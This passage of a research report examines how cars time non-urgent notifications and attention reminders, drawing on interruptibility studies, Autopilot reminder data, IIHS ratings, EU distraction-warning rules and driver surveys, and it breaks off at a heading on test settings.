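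## Predicting when an occupant can be interrupted

News of a slower route is still useful three minutes later, so the car can hold the message until the occupant has a moment to spare. Through a linked phone, the car can detect that a game has ended or a message has been sent, but not that someone's mind has wandered from a book or that the next minute of a lecture matters more than the last. Several researchers have therefore tried to use people's posture, movements and gaze to predict when they can be interrupted.

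### Asking people at random moments

The usual method is to interrupt people at random times during an ordinary activity and ask whether this is a good moment. Sensors record what each person was doing just before the question. The researchers label each recording "good" or "bad" according to the answer, then use most of the recordings to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new recordings into the same two groups. They test it on the rest. The timing has to be random because a classifier trained only on pauses would have no examples of busy people.

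Researchers predicted interruptibility in offices long before anyone applied the method to automated cars. *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, by Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues (2003), described 602 hours of recordings from the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, the administrators rated their interruptibility from 1 to 5 in response to a voice prompt. The researchers simulated sensors by paying students to watch the recordings and note anything a sensor could plausibly detect, such as a phone off the hook. The best model was 78 percent accurate at identifying whether a person was in the least interruptible state, compared with 68 percent for always guessing that they were not. Much of the improvement came from knowing whether anyone in the room was talking.

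Researchers then studied the problem on phones, which deliver around 60 to 100 notifications a day according to *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field. One approach in the survey is to deliver notifications when the user changes physical activity.

In *Is Now A Good Time?*, Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues (2019) used the method with people driving cars. They sent 63 drivers around a 25.8-kilometer loop of freeway, suburban and city roads. Every 30 to 120 seconds, a recorded voice asked "Is now a good time?", and drivers answered as if the car had non-critical information for them. They said yes to 77.9 percent of the 2,734 questions and no to 19.9 percent, and mostly stayed silent for the rest. Drivers tended to say yes when they were waiting at a red light or going straight at a steady speed. They were more likely to say no when braking or turning left. On the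 planned route, 19 percent of their yes-or-no answers were no, compared with 33 percent off it.

These patterns were too loose to allow accurate predictions from the car's speed, steering and pedals alone. A classifier set to identify 80 percent of the bad moments correctly accepted only 35 percent of the good ones. By a rough calculation from the totals, a car using that setting would have spoken at about 745 good moments and 109 bad ones, so 87 percent of its messages would have been well timed, compared with 80 percent if it had spoken at random. Even knowing exactly how the car would move over the next three seconds improved the predictions only somewhat.

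In *Learning When Agents Can Talk to Drivers Using the INAGT Dataset and Multisensor Fusion* (2021), Tong Wu and colleagues trained a neural network on data from the same drives. They found that a model tuned to avoid bad moments to interrupt still left the agent many chances to speak, and that most bad moments were short. A manual driver is often free again as soon as a turn is over, but an occupant absorbed in a film may not be free for an hour.

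### Seven hundred answers in an automated car

Wang, Gupta and Martelaro applied the method to automated driving in *Non-Emergency Notification Timing for Drivers Doing Non-Driving-Related Tasks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Their 22 participants, aged 18 to 40, used a desktop simulator built on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Each took the same commute of about 25 minutes on four different days, driving briefly by hand before switching on the automation.

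On the first day, participants did whatever they liked, and all but one brought a phone, tablet or laptop. On the other three days, in random order, they played the running game *Temple Run*, watched lectures on the history of food, and read science fiction stories. They earned extra money for distance covered in the game and for correct quiz answers about the lectures and stories, which gave them a reason to concentrate.

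Every one to five minutes, a short sound began repeating every three seconds, growing louder until the participant said whether this was a good moment for a non-emergency notification. Of the 700 answers, 444 (63.4 percent) were "good". Three people said "good" every time, and a few said "bad" throughout one or two of their drives.

After each drive, participants explained how they had decided. The researchers sorted the explanations into four groups:

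- Some people were always available, because the sound did not bother them or they could easily pause what they were doing.
- Some put their activity first, so any moment of active play or reading was bad and any break was good.
- Some judged by the content of the activity. An intense stretch of the game was a bad moment, as was a part of the lecture that might come up in the quiz.
- Some judged by their mental state, such as how tired they were or whether they were in a state of flow.

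Most participants gave the same kind of reason on every drive, though a few gave different reasons depending on the activity. Some reasons would be easier for a car to detect than others. A camera can detect that someone has put a tablet down, but the car would need information from the video itself to detect that a lecture has reached an important point. Tiredness or flow may show few outward signs.

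People also took longer to notice the sound during the lectures, an average of 5.97 seconds, compared with 4.10 during the game and 3.88 while reading. Since the sound kept getting louder, it was also louder by the time the lecture viewers noticed it. Multiple resource theory predicts this interference between the lecture and the sound. The 101-person experiment, with its loud beeps and paused video, did not find it, but it seems to occur with a gentle chime.

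Participants who noticed the sound quickly were not significantly more likely to say it came at a good moment. An alert could therefore come at a welcome moment and go unnoticed, or be noticed at once by someone who did not want to be interrupted. Even if a car can predict good moments, designers still need to choose a suitable modality for the alert.

### Choosing how cautious to be

The classifier used data from the 15 seconds before each sound. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked, their pupil size and their head movements. The tablet recorded touches and tilt, and the simulator recorded the car's movement and the traffic around it. The researchers left out the three people who always said "good", since they didn't need a prediction. That left 603 answers, 347 "good" and 256 "bad".

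They divided these answers into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. They could also make the classifier more cautious by giving less weight to good moments during training. The counts in the table come from the article, and the percentages are calculated from those counts. Precision is the share of messages that arrive at a good moment.

| Setting | Messages at good moments (of 347) | Messages at bad moments (of 256) | Precision | Good moments missed |
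| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No classifier, always send | 347 | 256 | 57.5% | 0% |
| Default | 255 | 96 | 72.6% | 26.5% |
| Middle | 193 | 51 | 79.1% | 44.4% |
| Cautious | 169 | 42 | 80.1% | 51.3% |

(The article's text gives the default setting a precision of 74.18 percent, slightly more than its own table implies.)

Moving from the default to the middle setting avoids 45 bad interruptions but misses 62 good moments to interrupt, or about 1.4 for each bad interruption avoided. Moving from the middle to the cautious setting avoids only 9 more bad interruptions and misses another 24 good moments, or about 2.7 for each. The cautious setting therefore makes more sense than the middle one only if one bad interruption is worse than missing two or three good moments.

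Missing a good moment often matters little, because the car can check again. Suppose it checks once a minute, starting when the message is ready, and each check is like a new random draw from the 603 answers. The car would send the message at 58 percent of checks on the default setting, after an average wait of about 43 seconds, and at 35 percent on the cautious setting, after an average of just under two minutes.

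The difference matters more when the message has a deadline. In the earlier example of a taxi that could not reach the passenger's address, the passenger had two minutes to choose another stopping place, which allows three checks a minute apart. After the third check, about 7 percent of such messages would still be unsent with the default setting, and about 27 percent with the cautious setting. The car would then have to send them whatever the passenger was doing. These figures are optimistic because they treat the checks as independent, and a passenger who is deep in a story at the first check probably still is at the third.

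The default setting therefore suits a message that will lose its value within a few minutes, such as a choice of drop-off point. The cautious setting suits a message that can wait for most of the trip, such as a suggestion to charge the car tomorrow. Neither setting is suitable for a takeover request, since even the default would have withheld the message at more than a quarter of the good moments and most of the bad ones.

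### Why the results get worse with a new user

The percentages above come from a fairly easy test. Because the researchers divided the answers into training and test sets at random, the classifier had usually trained on other answers from the same person on the same drive. Wang and colleagues also ran harder tests, all at the cautious setting, in which they kept certain people or activities out of the training data. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen good moment above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

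| What the classifier had trained on | Precision | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same person doing the same activity | 79.47% | 62.52% | 0.75 |
| The same person and the same activity, but never together | 74.05% | 58.51% | 0.67 |
| The same person, but not the activity | 72.38% | 60.57% | 0.68 |
| Other people only | 71.55% | 57.24% | 0.61 |

For a new user, the classifier was no more accurate than calling every moment good for an interruption, which would be right 57.5 percent of the time. Accuracy can understate how useful a cautious classifier is, because it counts a missed opportunity as heavily as a bad interruption. Precision was still well above 57.5 percent, so the predictions were of some use. But the AUC, which does not depend on how cautious the classifier is set to be, fell most of the way from 0.75 to chance (0.5).

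A classifier can score well on people in its training data without learning which moments are good for an interruption. Suppose Ana rates nine out of ten moments as good and Ben rates two out of ten as good. A classifier that only distinguishes Ana from Ben can predict "good" for all of Ana's moments and "bad" for all of Ben's, and it will be right 85 percent of the time. It has no basis for predicting the answers of Carla, who was not in the training data.

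Something like this probably happened in the study. When the researchers gave the classifier each participant's identity, the classifier relied heavily on that information, but its predictions hardly improved, possibly because the sensor data already identified them. Two of the most useful measurements were the average horizontal positions of the pupils, which partly depend on how far apart a person's eyes are and how the glasses sit on the face. When the researchers added the three people who always said "good", along with everyone's identity and activity, precision rose to 88.09 percent and identity became even more important.

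The office study has the same weakness. Hudson and colleagues divided the answers at random, so answers from all four administrators could appear in both the training and the test data. The 78 percent result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would have worked for a fifth administrator.

A private car can learn about its owner, so the test with a new user may underestimate its accuracy. The easy test still overestimates it, because the car would have to predict today's answers from last week's. The study could not test this, since each participant did each assigned activity on only one day. Wang and colleagues suggest that a car could ask new users about their preferences and occasionally invite feedback after a message. That would supply the missing answers, but every request for feedback would also interrupt the user.

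### What the sensors contributed

Head and eye movements mattered most. Without the gaze and pupil data, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.69. When the researchers also removed head movement, it fell to 0.55, close to chance. The video recordings may explain this, as they show many participants hunching over the tablet when they had to concentrate, then sitting up a little or glancing around between rounds of the game.

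No single measurement predicted the answers well, however. Variation in head rotation had the strongest correlation with "good" answers, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the answers.

Data about the car and the traffic contributed little to the predictions, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a difference from manual driving. However, they had told participants that road conditions were irrelevant to their judgment, which may have contributed to this result. The simulator also stood still, so participants could not feel the car brake or turn.

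*TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on real roads, found a larger role for the car's movements. Twenty-nine passengers rode around a 14.8-kilometer route in a car they believed was driving itself, because a mirrored partition hid the human driver. They could read, snack or use their phones, and said "now" whenever they wanted an explanation of what the car was doing. They did so an average of 4.5 times in about half an hour, though two never asked and one asked 19 times.

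The researchers measured how well several models could identify these moments, scoring them by balanced accuracy, where guessing gets 50 percent. The best model overall scored 75.6 percent with motion sensors alone and 84.3 percent when it also had the car's speed, throttle, brakes and steering. Adding heart and skin measurements from a wristband raised the score only to 86.4 percent, so most of the benefit was available without passengers wearing anything.

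These scores may also be too high. Each request appeared in only the training or the test data, but the same passenger could appear in both. The researchers also counted the five seconds after each request as part of the moment to predict, and a car would not have data from those seconds when deciding whether to speak.

The two studies addressed different questions, so their results can both be right. Tolerance for a message about tomorrow's charging depends mainly on the person, while a passenger's desire to know why the car has stopped depends a good deal on the stop itself. Vehicle data is therefore more useful for timing explanations of what the car is doing than for timing unrelated messages.

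### Cameras, seats and privacy

Few people would wear eye-tracking glasses on the way to work, so a real car would need a camera to follow their heads and eyes. A camera would have lost sight of some participants in the 2025 study just when they were most absorbed. One reclined with the tablet in front of her face, and another leaned over her reading with her face behind her hand and hair. If the camera cannot see a face and the message can wait, it is safer to assume the person is busy.

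A camera inside the car can also record who is traveling, who is with them, what they are reading and how tired they look. Research teams have tried to limit this privacy risk. The office workers could switch off the recording and have any stretch of it destroyed before anyone watched it. Martelaro and Ju (2022) made data from the manual drives in *Is Now A Good Time?* public through Stanford University, under terms that forbid using it to identify people. Kim and colleagues published ordinary video only of passengers who agreed to it. For the others, they released outlines of the body and face, along with thermal images and depth images, which show how far each point is from the camera.

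They also fitted the passenger's seat and backrest each with a grid of 1,024 pressure sensors. These sensors can detect a change of posture without recording a face, although bumps in the road disturb the readings. The models described above did not use the seat data, so it is still unclear how well the sensors could replace a camera for predicting when a passenger can be interrupted.

Avoiding a mildly annoying message is a weak reason to install a camera, even if the carmaker could process each image inside the car, keep only the angle of the head and delete the rest. The case is stronger if the car already has a camera to check the driver's attention, but occupants who accepted it for safety have not agreed to its use for timing notifications. They should be able to refuse that use and keep the safety function. The case is weakest in a driverless taxi, because most passengers are new to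 the car, so predictions will be least accurate, and passengers had no say in the choice of sensors.

### Waiting for the person to look up

Two participants in the 2025 study proposed the much simpler rule of sending the notification when they looked up to check the road. One said of reading, "If I am currently looking at [the] road then good." The rule needs only a rough estimate of where the head is pointing, with no training data and no record of the person's habits. It also fits *TimelyTale*, where passengers asked for explanations more often while relaxing or looking out of the window than while reading or using a phone.

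Someone who looks up is not always free to listen. A few people watching the lectures glanced at the road and then said it was a "bad" time to interrupt, probably because they were still following the speaker. A short text on the windshield would suit that glance better than a spoken message. Some people may never look up, so a rule that waits for them to do so needs a deadline, after which the car either sends the message or drops it.

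Wang and colleagues did not compare the classifier with this rule, although their recordings would allow it. They could count how many of the good and bad answers came just after the participant had looked up, and compare the result with the table of settings above. The simple rule would be the better choice for a taxi unless the classifier did clearly better for people who were not in its training data.

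Other options need no camera. A linked tablet can signal that a video has paused or a round has ended. The car can also wait for a fixed time. Hamid and colleagues found that a fixed 20-second delay helped even in the middle of a video.

The car could also let the person decide by showing a small icon that opens the message when touched. Some participants in the 2025 study wanted such a preview so they could respond according to the message's importance. The evidence from other settings is mixed. Semmens and colleagues describe an experiment by McFarlane in which people worked best when they could negotiate an interruption or when the system took account of how busy they were. Hudson and colleagues, writing about McFarlane's work, say that no single method was best.

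Occupants should be able to turn off the automatic timing of notifications, whatever method the car uses. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with two modes, one with notifications always on and one where the car times them. The three participants who said "good" to every sound would lose nothing by choosing the always-on mode, and would get their messages sooner.

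## Keeping alerts from being ignored or switched off

Occupants lose little by turning off alerts about a slower route. Turning off attention reminders is riskier, because a driver using partial automation is the only person checking the car's driving. Drivers may ignore reminders that are too mild, and have good reason to switch off ones that are often wrong.

### How a reminder escalates

Most attention reminders start mildly and grow stronger until the driver responds. A gentle start limits annoyance and is less likely to startle the driver into swerving or braking hard. The later stages add sound or vibration to reach drivers who are looking elsewhere. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence used by Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, in a 2020 Model 3.

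| Stage | Screen | Sound | Car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Small gray icon of hands on a wheel, a written instruction and a flashing blue light | None | Drives on |
| 2 | Red icon and faster flashing | One short burst | Drives on |
| 3 | Red icon and still faster flashing | Two short bursts | Drives on |
| 4 | Large red icon and a notice that automated steering is off for the rest of the drive | Continuous | Slows down and locks the driver out |

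The sequence could skip stages. A lockout prevents the driver from turning the automation back on, in this case until the next trip. In an earlier survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, regular users of such systems found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. The prospect of a lockout therefore gives drivers a reason to respond even if a beep doesn't bother them.

Slowing down in moving traffic carries its own risk. Most systems keep steering within the lane while they slow, and some also call for help in case the driver is ill.

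### Fourteen drivers over a month

Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people who each used a Model 3 as their own car for a month. Twelve were men, the average age was 39, and none had used partial automation before. The car measured turning force on the steering wheel to detect whether their hands were on it. The researchers' cameras recorded where the drivers looked and what they did with their hands.

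Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Of these, 98 percent ended at the first, silent stage, after an average of 3.07 seconds. The other 72 escalated and lasted 18.02 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel about 500 meters. Sixteen of the 72 ended in a lockout.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
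| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Average length of first-stage reminders | 3.45 s | 3.00 s | 3.00 s | 3.08 s |
| Lockouts | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

(All the figures except the lockouts are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between drivers.)

Drivers adapted to the reminders over the month. Escalated reminders became 64 percent less frequent, but first-stage reminders became 26 percent more frequent. The study had no comparison group without reminders. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts may mostly reflect that person's habits.

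The article's abstract also reports that people learned to respond faster, but the evidence for this is weak. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.77 seconds to put a hand on it in the first week and 2.81 seconds in the fourth. Only the first-stage reminders got shorter, by about 0.4 seconds.

The recordings also showed that in 52 percent of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder began. The car had not registered the hand because it measured force instead of touch. A resting hand gives little control over the steering, but the driver could reasonably see the reminder as a mistake.

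The silent icon also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56 percent during it, while time spent looking at the central screen rose from 12 to 32 percent. Their gaze returned to the road afterwards. Since the reminder is meant to restore attention, this initial distraction is a reason to start with a soft vibration or place the icon close to the driver's view of the road.

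### What earns a good rating

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit that funded the month-long study, also rates the safeguards in partial automation. Its criteria are in *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024). Times in the table are measured from the moment the driver stops paying attention. The first alert has to use two modalities at once, such as a message and a beep. The system then has to add a third modality or begin an emergency slowdown.

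| Rating for reminders | First alert in two modalities | Third modality or slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Within 10 s | Within 20 s |
| Acceptable | Within 15 s | Within 30 s |
| Marginal | Within 15 s | Not within 30 s |
| Poor | Not within 15 s | Any time or never |

IIHS rates emergency measures separately. A system should begin to slow the car within 35 seconds, call for help, and prevent the driver from using the system again for the rest of the drive. It gets a good rating for all three measures, acceptable for two, marginal for one and poor for none. IIHS runs most tests three times and counts the worst result. A poor rating for reminders adds 30 penalty points, which limits the overall rating to marginal at best.

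*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) reported the first results, which covered 14 systems. Four met the full requirements for reminders and three came close, but the other seven did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Lexus's Teammate system began audible and visual alerts after 4 seconds and started slowing the car after 16. A Nissan system gave its first alerts after about 6 seconds but did not add a third kind, a pulse of the brakes, until about 21 seconds, just too late for a good rating. General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system with all three emergency measures.

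No system earned a good overall rating. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The results cover software from early 2024 or before, and IIHS expected rapid improvement because a software update alone could fix some problems. A car can still win the basic Top Safety Pick award for 2026 without a good safeguard rating, because the requirements in IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) cover crash tests, headlights and pedestrian protection.

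The criteria for reminders reward early alerts in several modalities and do not penalize interrupting a driver who is already watching the road. A carmaker could therefore earn a good rating for reminders that irritate attentive drivers.

### The European distraction warning

All new cars and vans in the European Union have had to include a distraction warning since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Carmakers may design this warning to turn off automatically while partial automation is running, if the automation has its own suitable driver monitoring.

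The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) set out the technical rules, which concern glances toward a low zone that starts 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and typically includes the lap and the gear shifter. The zone excludes the windows and a 10-degree border around them.

| Speed | Longest look before a warning | Distance traveled in that time |
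| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 km/h or more | 6 s | 33 m at 20 km/h |
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 s | 49 m at 50 km/h, 126 m at 130 km/h |

In difficult conditions that the carmaker has declared in advance, the system may take up to 1.5 seconds longer. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and it may intensify until the driver looks up. The rules also require carmakers to design the system to minimize false alarms in real driving.

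Drivers may switch off the warning, but it comes back on each time they start the car. This protects people who turned it off once and forgot. But drivers whose cars often give false warnings have to go through the same menu on every trip to keep it off.

Research on crashes suggests that these limits are lenient. According to work cited by the European Commission, looking away from the road for more than two seconds significantly increases the risk of a crash. At 130 km/h, a driver who looks down travels 54 meters between the two-second point and the 3.5-second point, when the rules require a warning. A two-second limit would catch more dangerous glances, but it would also produce more warnings, including some for drivers briefly checking a control.

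Other countries may adopt the same approach. In March 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the European one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

### Who switches these alerts off

Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?*, written for the consumer group Which?, reports a representative survey of 1,584 British car owners in January 2025. In the survey, 46 percent said they turned off speed-limit alerts at least some of the time, 42 percent said the same of lane-keeping assistance, and 32 percent of attention or drowsiness monitoring. Many drivers found the technology annoying, distracting or even dangerous.

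Passingham, who had driven 11 different cars in three months, had similar complaints. Cars braked for crossroads that did not exist and wrongly warned him that he was 50 mph over the limit. Errors like these can also affect how drivers treat more accurate alerts, especially if a single menu controls several alerts or all the beeps sound alike.

The share of drivers who report switching off a safety system depends heavily on how the survey phrases the question. In the Which? survey, 34 percent turned off automatic emergency braking "at least some of the time". Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) reports that 21.3 percent disabled it outright in a summer 2026 survey of 1,350 British motorists, commissioned by a car dealership group. The second survey gave no figure for attention monitoring.

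American Subaru owners were much more positive. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 people whose cars had a camera that monitors drivers for distraction and drowsiness, even without automation. When it detects distraction, the car beeps three times and displays "keep eyes on road".

- 87 percent drove with the system on most or every time.
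- 70 percent wanted it again.
- Among those who used it, 64 percent agreed that it made them safer drivers.
- 19 percent believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash.

Only 4 percent had turned the system off in their personal settings, mainly because of too many alerts, annoyance and distraction.

The British and American results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who turns the monitoring off on one trip in ten would count as a person who switches it off in the British survey and as a regular user in the Subaru survey. The Subaru survey also covered only one system, while the British one covered cars of many makes, whose alerts vary in quality.

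The Subaru owners who answered the survey may have been unusually satisfied. Subaru invited 200,000 people, but only 1.7 percent completed it, and most of those respondents were men over 60. Their belief that the system made them safer is weak evidence that it did, since they had no way to compare their driving with and without it.

Part of the difference in attitude may come from how often the alerts sounded. More than half the Subaru owners remembered six or fewer distraction alerts in the previous 30 days. The Autopilot drivers averaged 276 reminders in a month, but only about five made a sound. Mueller and colleagues did not measure annoyance, so it is unclear how much the silent reminders bothered anyone. But the comparison suggests that people may tolerate a few beeps a month much better than several a day.

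### Why a fairly accurate system can be mostly wrong

A system that rarely makes mistakes can still give drivers mostly false alarms. Suppose a car checks the driver's attention 20,000 times, and the driver is distracted in 100 of those checks. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not the driver is distracted, it will give 95 correct alarms and 995 false ones.

The driver is distracted in 100 of the checks, and the system gives an alert in 95 of them. The driver is attentive in the other 19,900, but the system still gives an alert in 5 percent of them, which makes 995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,090 alerts, or about 9 percent, are justified. The table shows the results for other versions of this invented system.

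| System | Justified alerts | False alarms | Share justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 95 | 995 | 9% |
| Catches every distraction | 100 | 995 | 9% |
| Higher threshold: catches 80% and wrongly flags 1% | 80 | 199 | 29% |
| Better sensor: catches 95% and wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 199 | 32% |

Catching every real distraction hardly helps, because attentive moments are so much more common. Reducing mistakes during those moments helps a great deal.

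The same system will also seem better to some drivers than to others. For a driver distracted in 1 check out of 10, about 68 percent of the alerts would be justified. Careful drivers would get the highest proportion of false alarms, so they would have the most reason to turn the system off. They would also lose the least by doing so, unless they later became tired or less careful.

Real distraction is probably much more common than in the example. Cox and colleagues cite a large study of everyday driving that found visible distraction in nearly 52 percent of ordinary stretches and visible drowsiness in less than 2 percent. If a system detected both with 95 percent accuracy, about 95 percent of its distraction alerts would be justified, but at most 28 percent of its drowsiness alerts would be. These figures are only a rough guide, because many visible distractions, such as talking to a passenger,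 should not set off an alert.

The Subaru owners' answers fit this pattern. Only 12 percent of those who had received distraction alerts said they had never been distracted when alerted. Among those who had received drowsiness alerts, 81 percent said they had received one when they weren't drowsy, but 12 percent said they had received one when they were about to fall asleep. A system with many false alarms can therefore still give a few important warnings.

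Researchers who study alarms distinguish between compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms give people reason to comply less, and missed alarms give them reason to rely less. Under partial automation, designers should want high compliance and low reliance, because the absence of a reminder doesn't prove that the driver is watching the road well enough.

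Drivers can notice false alarms more easily than missed alerts, because someone absorbed in a phone is unlikely to realize that an alert should have sounded. Only 9 percent of the Subaru owners thought the system had failed to alert them when it could have, but this is weak evidence of how often it failed. People may therefore trust a system too little because of errors they notice, or too much because they overlook others.

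### Fewer, gentler or better explained

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but it delays alerts for drivers who are distracted. For partial automation, Mueller and colleagues instead suggest earlier reminders and faster escalation, though they note that this needs testing. A threshold that changes with the situation could partly resolve the conflict. Subaru's system already gives no distraction alert while the turn signal is on, and it may give one sooner if it detects an obstacle ahead.

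Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing body, also wants alerts to depend more on the actual threat, according to icar's *לא רק אתם שונאים את הצפצופים* (2026). A two-second look at the radio could pass without a beep on an empty road but would trigger one immediately behind a braking truck. But the car may fail to detect the truck, and under partial automation the driver is there partly to catch such failures. A long look away should therefore still trigger a reminder, even if the road appears clear.

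Graded alerts make each false alarm less disruptive, but they don't reduce the number of false alarms. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) suggests starting with an unobtrusive vibration, which drivers tend to find less annoying than sound, and adding sound only after repeated signs of distraction or clear evidence of danger. European rules allow this approach because they accept a visible message with a vibration and no beep. It could also earn a good IIHS rating for reminders if the message and vibration came within 10 seconds and the car added sound by 20 seconds. However, the gentle first stage must be noticeable and must not last too long.

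Explaining why an alert came helps most when the driver and the system disagree about what counts as distraction. Among Subaru owners who thought they had received a false alarm, 52 percent had been changing lanes, 37 percent had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate system, and 24 percent had been looking at the instrument cluster. Looking at the radio does take a driver's eyes off the road, and the alerts during lane changes probably came when drivers looked sideways without signaling.

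Cox and colleagues suggest that drivers might be more willing to accept the system if they better understood what it detects, but they did not test this. A long explanation during the alert would also give the driver something else to read. The car could instead keep the message short and show the reason once it has parked, for example "Two alerts today: looking at the center screen". If the alert sounds when the driver is already holding the wheel, an explanation will not satisfy them, and the maker would have to fix the sensor.

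Carmakers also need a reason to make these improvements. Euro NCAP has awarded points for driver assistance, but its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, complained in an interview quoted by Passingham that makers "went for it just to get the points" instead of building good systems. An engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, told Passingham that the most insurable car is often not the one with the fewest false interventions.

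Some ratings now take annoyance into account. *New ANCAP Rules Target Nagging Beeps, Buttons and Door Handles* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that ANCAP, which rates cars in Australia, gives points in 2026 for driver monitoring that does not beep at people who are already watching the road. *Trop de bips dans votre voiture neuve ?* (Baut, 2026) reports that Euro NCAP plans to penalize cars that beep too much from 2029. If a penalty depended only on the number of beeps, a carmaker could avoid it with a system that misses more real distractions. Assessors should therefore count both false alarms and missed distractions.

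Even a good alert system will annoy some drivers, so the designer must decide whether they can turn it off. In ordinary driving, an off switch that resets at the next start is a reasonable compromise. Under partial automation, the reminders should stay on while the automation is on. A driver who finds them unbearable can still turn off the automation and drive manually.

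## Testing a warning before relying on it

A warning can do well in a half-hour experiment and still annoy drivers enough that they switch it off a month later. Before relying on a result, an assessor needs to know what the researchers measured, how closely the setting resembled real driving, and whether enough people took part.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | How researchers collect it | What it can miss |
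| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived safety | Ratings of statements such as "I felt safe" | The actual risk |
| Trust | A questionnaire, usually after the ride | Whether the car deserves the trust |
| NASA-TLX workload | Ratings on six scales after the ride | A few seconds of overload during it |
| Detection response task | Button presses in reply to a small, frequent signal | What is taking up the person's attention |
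| Situation awareness questions | Questions about the traffic, often during a pause | Anything the researchers did not ask about |
| Gaze | Eye tracking | Whether the person took in what they looked at |
| Takeover time | Seconds from the request to the first deliberate input | Whether that input was a good one |
| Takeover quality | Braking, steering, safety margins or expert ratings | Dangers outside the chosen measure |

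Ratings of safety and trust depend on what people think they are rating. In *When2Talk*, for instance, people rated their trust in the car's decision to speak, not in its driving. Excitement can also raise scores. In *Usability Assessments in User Studies on Human-Machine Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Albers (2024) found that people who tried automated driving on a test track performed somewhat worse than people in a simulator but tended to give higher ratings. Several participants also switched on the wrong driving mode without noticing, so these mistakes could not affect their opinion of the design.

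NASA-TLX, a NASA questionnaire from the 1980s, covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, people also compare the six scales in pairs to show which mattered most. Many researchers now skip that step and average the ratings, or use only the mental demand scale. An average can hide the cause of a problem. An alert that scores 90 out of 100 for frustration and 30 on the other scales averages 40, and so does one that scores 90 for time pressure and 30 on the rest. The designer might fix the first with a softer sound and the second with earlier notice.

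The detection response task, used in the study of Gemini Live, measures workload during the drive, but it also adds some because it is an extra task. A vibrating device like the one in that study could also mask a vibrating takeover request, so a small light would be a better signal when testing that kind of request.

Situation awareness questions work best when they cover facts that the driver needs and the display has not already supplied. The takeover-request experiment described earlier asked about the speed limit, which the display had shown. Researchers should also deduct points when people report hazards that were not there.

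### How a fast takeover can be a bad one

Suppose a car traveling at 100 km/h warns its driver to take over 7 seconds before it would reach a stopped truck. One driver, Ana, responds after 1.5 seconds by steering into the next lane without looking. A car in that lane is 20 meters behind her and traveling at 130 km/h, so it will hit her in 2.4 seconds unless its driver brakes. Another driver, Ben, takes 3 seconds to respond to the same warning because he checks his mirror and sees the other car. He then brakes at a moderate 4 meters per second squared and stops about 15 meters short of the truck.

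Ana has the better takeover time but nearly caused a crash. Minimum time to collision, a common measure of takeover quality, could also favor her. It is the smallest value, during the maneuver, of the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. If Ana clears the truck's lane 2 seconds after she starts to steer, her minimum for the truck is 3.5 seconds, while Ben's is 2.7. The researchers would notice the danger only if they also calculated the minimum for the car behind.

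Braking and steering are just as easy to misread. Hard braking may be a panicked reaction or the right response to a late warning, and a large sideways movement may come from poor control or a successful swerve. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover quality also depends on how busy drivers' eyes and minds are and how well they understand the situation.

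Experts who watch video of each takeover can catch errors that don't show up in a single measure, such as takeover time. Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, had experts rate takeovers this way in a simulator study of 31 drivers, who had 15 seconds' notice. When drivers waited for the request, they looked at the road within a second and took control after 3 to 4 seconds on average. The experts found errors in 56 to 69 percent of these takeovers, depending on the session, but rated only one as critical. The usual errors were jerky steering, crossing a lane marking, passing too close to something and forgetting to signal. Drivers had about 11 seconds to spare, so lack of time is unlikely to explain most of the errors. On average, drivers said they felt safe during takeovers.

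### What videos, simulators and roads can support

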